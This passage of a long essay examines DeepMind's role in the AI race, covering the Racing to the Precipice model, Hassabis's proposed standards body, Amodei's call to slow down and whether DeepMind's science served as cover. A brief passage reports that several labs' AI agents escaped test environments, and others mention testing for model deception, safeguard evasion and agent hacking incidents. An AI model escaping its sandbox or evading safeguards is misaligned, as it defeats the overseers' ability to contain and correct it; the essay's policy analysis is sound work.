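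### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real laboratories can also choose a level of care between full and none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

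If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

and if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

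With μ and the enmity e both at 1, two teams choose a safety of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five. The inputs are made up, so these figures aren't estimates of any real risk, but they show how much the risk in the model depends on the number of teams and on how much each team minds losing.

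Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information increased the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at about 67% if they also learn each other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for verification, although the information in the model is about how capable teams are, not how careful they are. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory was following its safety rules without telling its rivals how good its next AI system was.

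The formula also helps explain why patience was easier in biology. If another group had solved protein folding first and given the results away, biologists would have gained just as much. DeepMind would have lost some glory, but its enmity should have been low, and in the model low enmity leads to high safety. A company that expects AGI to transform the whole economy will mind much more if a rival gets there first.

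### From one project to several

Hassabis originally hoped to avoid a race by having only one serious project. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project, until they had built a safe superintelligence. The biographer Sebastian Mallaby reports that the idea came up repeatedly. He spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to the Indian news site The Wire. A single team would have no competitive reason to cut corners. But the plan works only if everyone else who could build AGI agrees to join, or at least stay out, and trusts whoever is in charge.

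DeepMind could not pay for its own part of the plan. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped investing by late 2012, partly because the research was expensive. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and in 2014 he sold the company to Google, largely because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook. He also turned down Elon Musk, an early DeepMind investor who said he wanted to safeguard the technology for humanity. Musk stayed bitter about the rejection.

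In 2015 Musk and another technology investor, Reid Hoffman, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard the laboratory's plans. They then backed a new rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis regarded this as a betrayal. The meeting was meant to make DeepMind's project safer, but it may have helped to create OpenAI, whose founders were reacting partly to DeepMind and to the prospect of Google controlling AGI.

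DeepMind and OpenAI had competed for years before the public paid much attention. In late 2022, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. This closely fits the definition of a race, since OpenAI moved faster because of what it expected a competitor to do. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

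### Whether DeepMind started it

DeepMind helped start the race, but its celebrated science played a limited part. OpenAI's founders announced OpenAI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol and years before AlphaFold. They were responding to DeepMind's openly declared plan to build AGI and to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Musk's quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, probably mattered more than any scientific result.

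There is also good evidence that others would have tried to build AGI without DeepMind. Thiel's other complaint in 2012 was that the field had become too mainstream, and Facebook wanted its own laboratory. ChatGPT came from making language models much larger. DeepMind had underestimated the power of that approach around 2019, and Hassabis and his colleagues had looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering. So the idea that made the race so intense didn't come from DeepMind, and OpenAI would still have had it if DeepMind had shown restraint.

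But this shows only that someone would probably have built large language models, not that several companies had to rush them to market. Competition between the United States and China, often cited by people who consider the race inevitable, doesn't explain the founding of OpenAI, which grew out of rivalries among a few Americans and one British laboratory. Governments more hostile to each other than today's United States and China have also agreed to limit nuclear weapons. I think that some competition was very likely, but that its timing and intensity depended on a failed purchase, a personal quarrel and a false rumour.

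Google could have taken a slower path by keeping DeepMind as a scientific laboratory and leaving chatbots to its other researchers, although after 2014 that decision was no longer Hassabis's alone. This would have done little to slow anyone else. In the five-team example, the risk falls only from 80% to 75% if one team drops out. For the field as a whole, a slower path required an agreement that nobody had negotiated and a way to check that everyone was keeping it.

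Since XLand and Gato came before ChatGPT, the race also explains the speed of DeepMind's later work much better than it explains the aim.

### A pause, or a CERN for AI

In March 2023, critics of the race published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hassabis refused to sign. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would stop, that nobody would monitor them, and that China would have to join. He also argued that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so that by the end a talented programmer might be able to build dangerous AI at home. He thought there was some hope in 2023 because the few leading developers all knew each other.

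The point about monitoring is right, but it applies only to an unverified pause. The argument about chips also counts against Hassabis's own ideal, because if AGI took twenty years longer, chips would improve and outsiders would have more time to catch up. He could reply that his scientists would spend those years learning how to control AI, which they couldn't do under a moratorium on all research, but the outsiders would still have better chips.

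Hassabis had in mind a CERN-like institution for those scientists, which would have overseen the last steps to AGI. The Wire's reviewers count it among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. They say that the arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed by 2025 that the race had many serious contestants and was therefore "essentially ungovernable". That goes too far, since more contestants make agreement harder but not impossible. A bigger weakness of the plan is that the leading AI companies have much less reason to merge than CERN's members had to work together. CERN's members share a machine that none of them would build alone, and they have no product to sell from it, while the AI companies can each build their own models and earn billions from them. Hassabis has since settled for trying to be present when people make the important decisions.

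### The standards body

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a more modest plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that at present "we are locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

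The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary".

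The month before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and said he wanted the new body to be working before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models.

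Compulsory tests would solve part of the two-laboratory problem, because no developer would fall behind by waiting if every other developer had to wait too. Developers would also have a strong reason to comply, since they could otherwise lose access to the American market. But if the tests took place just before release, laboratories could still compete as hard as ever until then. They could also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, much as Google uses AlphaEvolve to make Gemini cheaper to train.

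Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of superhuman AI, complained that the proposal had no plan for dealing with a model that turned out to be dangerous. In the compulsory stage, the developer at least couldn't deploy such a model in the United States. Soares's complaint is fairer for models that stay inside a company. The provision for a slowdown is the part that could bring back Hassabis's slower path, but he gives it half a sentence and doesn't say who would order a slowdown or punish a laboratory that ignored it.

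Another gap is foreign developers' incentive to comply. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the only one Hassabis offers is access to the American market. That may persuade a company with many American customers, but it means little to a Chinese one that sells mostly at home or gives its models away.

Another risk is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to hold back smaller ones. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents the exemption for start-ups and academic models as an answer to this risk. But the exemption protects a start-up only until its model is good enough to compete with Gemini, which is when an established company would most want to slow it down. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board would be independent, which would help, but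 most of the money would still come from the industry. He also expects companies to see the "frontier" label as prestigious. That might encourage them to cooperate with the tests, but it would also give them another reason to reach the frontier.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should improve its models more slowly. He asked companies to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, leading laboratories to coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, and democratic and authoritarian governments to cooperate. Hassabis replied the next day that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", and mentioned his own proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

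Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) notes that Hassabis made no such commitment for DeepMind. By then he was its chair, no longer its chief executive, so he may not have been free to make one. The commitment still matters because permanent evaluators would detect a broken promise much sooner than tests before each release would, and quick detection makes mutual care stable in the repeated game. Hassabis's support would have carried more weight if Google had made the same commitment.

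Critics disagreed about whether Amodei was asking for too much or too little. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for new rules while seeking an exemption from the competition law his agency enforces. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look much like a cartel. However, it is a better argument for having a government supervise the agreement than for having no agreement at all.

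Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, even without coordinating. In effect, he denied that a laboratory benefits from racing ahead on its own 4. But Fladgate also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that their agents had escaped from test environments, so any incentives they had weren't enough to prevent this.

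The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders thought slowing down was "not enough" and called for a treaty between the United States and China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, supported Amodei but said the pace of research was too important for the laboratories to decide. In the two-laboratory game, companies that set their own limits still gain by breaking them, which supports Sunak's point.

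Hassabis gave another warning at a summit in Dublin in October, calling the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and saying worse ones could come within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). By early December, nobody appeared to have set up the standards body he had proposed.

The British government had started a separate effort by then. After speaking to Hassabis and Amodei, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the principles he wants countries to accept, which include human control, prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. Those checks could provide some of the verification that a slower path needs, but the principles don't limit the speed of development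 or penalize countries or companies that break the agreement.

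## What it means to call science a cover

Competition helps explain why DeepMind hurried after 2022, but it doesn't explain why the laboratory had spent years on proteins and eye scans. People who call the science a cover think they can explain that, although they may mean any of three things:

- **Concealment:** DeepMind chose scientific projects to hide that it was building AGI.
- **Reputation as a motive:** DeepMind chose them partly for the good name they would bring.
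- **Reputation as an effect:** the projects made the pursuit of AGI look better or draw less scrutiny, whatever anyone intended.

The claim that DeepMind used science to hide its aim needs the most evidence. Someone would have to identify people DeepMind hid its aim from, and show that it chose science for that purpose. Reputation was a motive if DeepMind sometimes chose a project over an equally good one because it would make more headlines. Science had the effect of a cover, whatever DeepMind's motives, if people judged its general systems more kindly, or examined them less closely, than they would have without the science.

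### A goal stated in public

DeepMind was first mentioned in public in August 2010, three months before its official founding, when Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" with the company's logo on the opening slide. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), his real reason for being there was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel later put up £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. AGI attracted the money, so it would have made little sense for DeepMind to hide that goal.

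The Singularity Summit audience was unlikely to object to AGI, but Hassabis also told the Observer, a national newspaper, that he expected AGI to master subjects from cancer to financial systems. Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century", according to tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

DeepMind did adjust its emphasis. As it entered its tenth year, it called itself "an established scientific organisation" and listed work on hospital patients, ecology in the Serengeti and wind energy. Hodson reports that its researchers had to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper, and that the company thought it had to proceed carefully "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI". *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body, calls some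 of his wording strategic. A reader who would rather not think about losing control of AI could take his remarks on safety to be about jobs. Yet the proposal openly calls for safeguards "to maintain control" of systems that improve themselves.

This record supports a complaint about tone but not a charge of concealment, because anyone who looked DeepMind up at any point could have learned what it wanted to build.

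### The Critic and Suleyman

The harshest published version of the charge is The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a review of Mallaby's book. It calls the Atari games, AlphaGo and AlphaFold "showcase demonstrations" and credits Hassabis with a talent for showmanship. It suggests that AGI itself may be "a cynical exercise in deception", with Hassabis as an unusually persuasive salesman, but it does not accuse him of hiding AGI behind science. If AGI is a deception, the science would have made an implausible goal look credible.

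The review's argument depends heavily on AGI being implausible. It says few serious practitioners believe AGI is imminent, and names the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun among the doubters. But Bengio, who is at least as distinguished, takes the prospect seriously enough to be building an alternative to superhuman agents. The review also makes the odd complaint that AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, which it was never designed to do. The lack of an approved drug would have been a better objection.

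The Critic also cites Mallaby's report that Mustafa Suleyman was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his employees. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and worked closely with Hassabis for years, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he left under difficult circumstances and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, and the review doesn't say what Hassabis was dissembling about. The tianpan.co summary of Mallaby's book describes Hassabis as averse to misleading people with technically true statements. Both descriptions may be accurate at different times, but neither is about why he chose to work on proteins.

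Apart from Suleyman, those making the charge are mostly journalists and anonymous insiders. One example is the Chinese article that accused Hassabis of tearing down the bridge after crossing the river. The academics who have commented on the break-up of the AlphaFold team are much more relaxed. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group did some of the work that AlphaFold built on, told Scientific American she would have done exactly the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

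### Choosing science for its good name

The claim about motives usually starts from John Moult's remark that protein structure let DeepMind show clearly whether it had succeeded. A clear test would suit a laboratory that wanted publicity, but it would also suit a team that was afraid of fooling itself, and Hassabis had reason to fear that. At his video game company, Elixir, he was so convinced of his plans that engineers stopped telling him what they couldn't do, according to the tianpan.co summary. The company closed in 2005. "You can get self-delusional thinking," he said later. A blind contest like CASP is a good remedy for that. Hassabis gave a similar reason for DeepMind's early work on games. McDowell reports that he told the Stanford audience games were the "perfect proving ground" for algorithmic ideas.

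The choice of problem is therefore weak evidence for either motive. Suppose a laboratory that mainly wants renown would pick a problem like protein folding 90% of the time, and one that mainly wants to test its methods would pick it 80% of the time. Learning that DeepMind picked it should then raise the odds that it mainly wants renown by only an eighth.

Three people familiar with the effort said that Hassabis targeted a Nobel Prize as a business objective for DeepMind, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. Many scientists would like a Nobel, but treating one as a business objective implies that he expected the company to gain from it too. The sources are anonymous, and some people who have worked with him also complain that he put science ahead of making money, so the sources may have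 meant the remark as a criticism of his priorities.

DeepMind had a practical need for a good reputation. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and lost £282 million. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was known for cutting back loss-making subsidiaries, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". Hodson argues that DeepMind unveiled its advances carefully to remind the executives above it of its value to Google's reputation. "They just want to have some PR", a Google employee said of DeepMind's claim to have cut the energy bill of Google's data centres by 40%.

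The free release of AlphaFold complicates this story. Scientific American says that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. If Google as a whole had wanted AlphaFold for publicity, giving it away would have been the obvious plan, and there would have been little to argue about. The friction suggests that some people at Google did not think prestige was enough. We can infer less about Hassabis's motives, because giving AlphaFold away was the best way both to help biologists and to become famous among them.

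On this evidence, reputation probably was one of the motives. That is a fairly mild finding, since reputation also motivates some of the research at most universities. It becomes more serious if DeepMind wanted that reputation to protect its work on AGI, but this depends on whom it was trying to impress. Hodson's evidence is about Alphabet's executives, who knew that DeepMind was building AGI and were paying for it.

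### Project Mario

Besides money, DeepMind's founders wanted those executives to grant them independence from Google. They tried for years to win it, an effort that Mallaby calls Project Mario.

In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to one of Hodson's sources. If DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. The founders later suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google turned them down and ended the talks in 2021, according to The Verge Today, which draws on Parmy Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal.

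This history counts against The Critic's suspicion that AGI was a sales pitch, because people who were only pretending to build AGI would have had little reason to hire senior barristers to decide who would own it.

The founders did keep their agreement about who would control AGI secret. The public didn't know about it until Hodson reported it in 2019, and even then nobody had published the names of the board's members. So for about five years, the public could know what DeepMind hoped to build but not who would be in charge of it. It is reasonable to be annoyed about that, especially as a board that includes all three founders is a fairly weak check on them. But science had little to do with the secrecy, since DeepMind would have needed lawyers and non-disclosure agreements to keep the arrangement quiet even if it had never worked on protein folding.

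Science did serve as leverage. Hodson lists favourable publicity and the loyalty of DeepMind's staff as sources of Hassabis's power over his only shareholder. In that sense, the science may have given AGI research some cover from Google's managers, but not enough to win the argument. AlphaFold 2 won at CASP in late 2020, and Google ended the talks a few months later.

### What the good name did

An unintended effect is plausible but hard to measure. DeepMind's work with British hospitals shows that a reputation can help, but only to a point. DeepMind set up a health division in February 2016 and had agreements with four large NHS hospitals by the end of 2017. Suleyman promised that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services, and set up a panel of independent reviewers. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit over concerns that the panel was more window-dressing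 than oversight, according to people familiar with his departure. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that its members could speak openly and that this was a more radical form of governance than Bracken expected.

In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. The hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. By then, the British information commissioner had found that one partner hospital broke the law in handling patient data. Good works may have helped DeepMind gain access to hospitals, but they did not prevent regulatory scrutiny. The case concerns medical records, so it is little evidence of whether people were less critical of DeepMind's work on AGI.

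The December 2025 partnership with the British government is a more relevant case because it combines science with general models. It includes the automated materials laboratory, which is to use Gemini, so a minister who announces the laboratory is also, less conspicuously, welcoming Gemini into British science. This would count as cover only if officials asked fewer questions about Gemini than they would have asked a supplier without AlphaFold, and a launch announcement can't show whether they did. One comparison counts against the idea of cover. Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei as well as Hassabis before announcing the Manchester Compact. Anthropic has no equivalent of AlphaFold, so running a leading AI laboratory seems to be enough to get a hearing.

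Press coverage offers better evidence. The Times Magazine described Hassabis running a company of 700 people by day, then staying up until around four in the morning to do research and remind himself why he ran it. DeepMind hosts a copy of the profile. The account may all be true, but it makes the company look like a way for Hassabis to fund his late-night research.

Mallaby's biography seems to have a similar effect at greater length. In *The Infinity Man*, a largely favourable review in The Chip Letter, the reviewer says the portrait is meant to reassure readers that they would rather Hassabis reached AGI first than Elon Musk or Sam Altman. The reviewer points out that this doesn't answer whether anyone should be building AGI, given the risks, and suspects that Mallaby grew too close to Hassabis over their conversations in a North London pub.

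Science could most plausibly work as cover by focusing people on who should build AGI, so that they may forget to ask whether it should be built at all. A Nobel laureate who wants to understand nature is an appealing person to lead such a dangerous project. This effect could occur without anyone planning it. Someone could test for it by giving two groups of readers the same description of an AGI project, mentioning AlphaFold to only one group, and then asking both how much outside oversight the project needs.

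Fame can also increase scrutiny. When a few dozen researchers were reassigned, the Financial Times and Scientific American reported it because the researchers had built AlphaFold. Hardly anyone would accuse a company without a scientific reputation of betraying an ideal if it moved its staff to chatbots.

### Sincere but overridden

On a third reading of DeepMind's history, Hassabis sincerely wanted to build AGI for science and to take his time, but commercial pressure overrode his plans for the timing and the order. On this reading, science was not a cover, and narrow science was never meant to replace AGI. The Economist gives a short version in its summary of a podcast with Mallaby, which describes Hassabis as "swept into a commercial and geopolitical contest that he never expected".

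The best evidence against the cover reading is that science seems to have set Google back in the race. Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* says that in past years Hassabis worked against some efforts that could have brought in new revenue or strengthened Alphabet against its rivals. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* puts Google's models roughly six months behind the frontier on coding, and suggests that Hassabis was not focused on the work by which people mostly judge Google's progress. Millicosm's *Book Review* complains that someone who believed AGI was near would have put more into coding assistants and less into quantum chemistry. That complaint fits poorly with the cover reading, because if science had been a front for the race, one would expect Hassabis to neglect it when it got in the way.

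Hassabis's allies inside Google deny that he neglected the business. If they are right, the third reading loses some of its best evidence.

Other people at Google have described the same pressure. Jeff Dean, who led much of its AI research, left in August 2026 with three other senior engineers to start Discovery Loop, a company that will work on machine learning, science and engineering. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean told the New York Times the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Evidently he thought such decisions would be harder to make at a public company.

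The third reading's weakness is the word "overridden", which makes Hassabis sound more passive than he was. He had hoped for a single AGI project partly to prevent a race, so he can't have been entirely surprised by one. He also chose to sell to Google, gaining computing power but giving up much of his control. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, interprets the sale as a decision "to prioritize being a scientist over being Ender", the boy commander in a novel Hassabis loved.

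Some of the pressure came from inside. Mallaby, in a passage quoted by The Chip Letter, writes that Hassabis "saw no choice but to rush forward" after ChatGPT, but also that he was furiously competitive. The Chip Letter calls the account of his constraints plausible, though "perhaps also conveniently" so. When Google merged its laboratories in 2023, Hassabis told staff that he believed the merger would get them to their future faster. A commenter on *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* thought the letter read like the work of someone "forced to fall in line", because Hassabis never said in it that the merger was the right decision, but the tone of a corporate memo is weak evidence for that.

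### Telling the readings apart

Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute is consistent with every reading of DeepMind's motives. AlphaFold's accuracy, its millions of users and the Nobel Prize would be the same whether DeepMind wanted cures, a good reputation or a step towards AGI. The observations below would be more useful because they would differ depending on the motive.

| Observation | Narrow science was the plan | Science was a cover | Pressure overrode a sincere aim |
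|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and staff before ChatGPT | Mostly for science | Mostly for general systems, while science got the publicity | Large shares for both |
| Reasons in project records | Benefits and safety | Press, prizes and influence | Scientific value and progress towards AGI |
| Useful science that makes no headlines | Continues | Gets little money from the start | Continues until products need the people |
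| Who pushed to move scientists to Gemini | Google, against DeepMind's wishes | DeepMind's leaders, once the science had paid off | Google, or DeepMind's leaders under protest |
| What Hassabis does with more freedom | Builds narrow tools and leaves AGI alone | Uses science mainly to promote general models | Does more science and still pursues AGI |

Only the last row has any evidence so far. Since August 2026 Hassabis has had few direct reports, and he told staff he would spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs. Sundar Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI". The third reading predicts this combination of science and AGI, though a few months is a short test and a new title at Alphabet doesn't give him complete freedom.

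The agent research suggests that narrow science was never the whole plan. To tell which of the other two readings is right, outsiders would need documents that Google has kept private. The most useful would be the correspondence about moving the AlphaFold researchers. If it showed that Hassabis objected, it would be much better evidence of his sincerity than another interview, but if the moves were his idea, the third reading would be hard to defend.

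## Prestige science as a way to hire researchers

Google could move the AlphaFold researchers to other work only because they already worked there. Some critics think people joined DeepMind to do science, accepted terms they would have refused from a chatbot company, and later ended up building chatbots.

### How the exchange works

Scientists work partly for recognition. It goes to the first person to publish a discovery, and it brings better colleagues, resources for more research and occasionally a prize. Scientists who want recognition will also want to choose their problems and publish their results. A company that allows both can hire the same scientist for a lower salary or spend the same amount on a better one.

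A success like AlphaFold helps DeepMind recruit researchers who might produce its next famous result. A job at the laboratory that solved a fifty-year-old problem looks good to future employers, and good researchers like to work with other good researchers.

The company can later change a researcher's work, since few employers promise anyone a research topic for life. Suppose DeepMind offers a researcher £300,000 a year and a rival offers £360,000. She values the freedom to do science at £75,000 a year, so she joins DeepMind. If DeepMind then moves her to a product team, she loses that freedom and still earns £60,000 less than the rival offered. She will leave once the extra pay outweighs what she would lose by moving, such as colleagues, unfinished work and unvested shares. Until then, DeepMind employs her as a product engineer for £60,000 a year less than the rival would pay.

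Using prestige science to hire researchers works unusually well in AI because their skills transfer to language models. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, which is also central to language models, so someone who can improve a protein predictor has most of the skills needed to improve Gemini. By contrast, a drug company that hired a chemist to do basic research could not easily turn her into a programmer.

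### Stern's comparison of job offers

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) tested whether researchers accept lower pay to do science. Simply comparing salaries at companies that do and don't allow publishing could hide any discount, because companies that allow it may attract better researchers, who can command higher pay anywhere.

Stern addressed this by comparing different job offers made to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates, most of them finishing temporary research posts, just before they chose a permanent job. The 66 people in his sample had 166 research offers between them, and the offers had an average salary of a little over $60,000.

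When Stern compared all the offers together, permission to publish made almost no difference to pay. When he compared only offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Of the 53 people who also ranked their offers in the survey, only 16 (30%) ranked the best-paid job highest for freedom to choose projects. With two or three offers each, about 40% would have done so by chance.

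The 25% figure is shaky because it depends on the few offers that forbade publishing. More than nine in ten offers allowed it, so only about a dozen of the 123 with usable salary data can have forbidden it. The estimate also became smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs, which are the least like a job at DeepMind. But even without those jobs, employers that rewarded publishing most strongly offered about 20% less than those that rewarded it least. Researchers therefore probably do accept lower pay in exchange for being able to publish, though how much lower is uncertain.

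Stern also suggests that biologists may have an unusually strong taste for science. And how a biologist chose between $60,000 jobs in 1999 is a poor guide to how an AI researcher chooses when several rich companies are bidding for her. A highly paid researcher can afford to give up more pay for work she likes. But Google Brain also published its research before the merger, so DeepMind could not have set itself apart just by allowing people to publish. It would have needed to offer better problems or more prestige.

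### DeepMind's wage bill

DeepMind spent heavily on staff. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018) puts its wage bill at £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017 and £400 million in 2018. According to Business Insider, Hassabis said in 2017 that the company had around 700 employees, so that year's average cost was about £286,000 per person, including pensions and travel. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* says that many of its researchers earned £1 million a year or more.

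The later figures are harder to interpret. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows staff and related costs falling from £969 million in 2021 to £595 million in 2022. The 2024 edition shows them rising to £826 million in 2023 and £1,012 million in 2024. These totals include share awards and depend on how much the other Alphabet companies that formally employ the staff charge DeepMind for them. The accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average headcount, as FutureSearch points out, so average pay can't be calculated from them.

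Highly paid researchers may still have accepted a discount. Someone who earned £300,000 at DeepMind may have turned down £400,000 elsewhere, or may have had no better offer. Stern could tell the difference because he asked people about the offers they refused, which company accounts don't record.

The accounts help show how small a pay discount would make prestige science worthwhile. Suppose the AlphaFold team had 40 people at the 2017 average cost, or about £11 million a year. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts staff costs for 2018 at £398 million. If AlphaFold's prestige had persuaded all of DeepMind's staff to accept 3% less pay than they otherwise would have, the saving would have covered the team's pay. Computing would have cost extra, and the prestige might equally have brought better people rather than cheaper ones. Still, a company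 could sensibly fund a project like AlphaFold for its effect on hiring, even if the project never earned anything. There is no direct evidence that Google reasoned this way.

DeepMind's accounts for 2022 gave its mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, the mission became building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". The report also added the business risk that other Alphabet companies might fail to attract and retain the people DeepMind relied on. DeepMind's academic donations and sponsorships fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024.

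This is limited evidence. The director who signed the accounts was not Hassabis, and few researchers choose an employer by reading its filings at Companies House. Donations had also been only £5.5 million in 2021, when AlphaFold's reputation was near its height. But dropping the word "science" from the company's mission was an odd choice if science was still its main attraction to researchers in 2023, when it had begun to worry about keeping staff.

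### Why people joined

Recruits' recollections would be better evidence than other people's accounts. Pushmeet Kohli remembers expecting to meet a chief executive and meeting a scientist instead, which fits the idea that science helped Hassabis hire. But Kohli went on to run the company's scientific programme, so he got the work the meeting had led him to expect. Researchers who joined for science and ended up working on a product might remember their recruitment differently.

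Mallaby's biography describes several occasions on which Hassabis won people over. According to The Critic, he could dazzle both investors and potential recruits who held doctorates. This is evidence of his charm, and only indirectly of science's appeal to researchers. He had persuaded investors to fund AGI before DeepMind had any famous results, and he could have used the same charm to recruit researchers to a laboratory that never worked on proteins.

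Besides prestigious science, from 2014 DeepMind could offer researchers higher salaries than any university could, and Google's computing power, which few universities could match. It also offered the chance to build AGI, a goal it had been open about from the start, and some researchers presumably joined for that reason. They might see a move from protein research to Gemini as a promotion to the main project, and Google would not have broken any understanding with them by asking them to move.

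OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough comparison. Both hired enough excellent researchers to overtake Google at times, without a scientific achievement like AlphaFold to attract them. Prestige science therefore can't have been necessary for staffing a leading AI laboratory. It may still have brought DeepMind people whom OpenAI could not have hired, particularly those who would otherwise have stayed in universities. Measuring this effect would require asking DeepMind's recruits what other job offers they had, as Stern did with biologists.

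Comparing the author lists of DeepMind's scientific papers and Gemini reports would show how many people worked on both. A large overlap would show that the scientific programme supplied labour for Gemini, but not why those people joined DeepMind or whether they minded working on Gemini. Author lists can also include people who contributed very little, so the count would need evidence of how long each person spent on Gemini.

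### The 2025 publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth releasing (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether.

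One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that led to ChatGPT. Google's managers therefore had a commercial reason to become more secretive.

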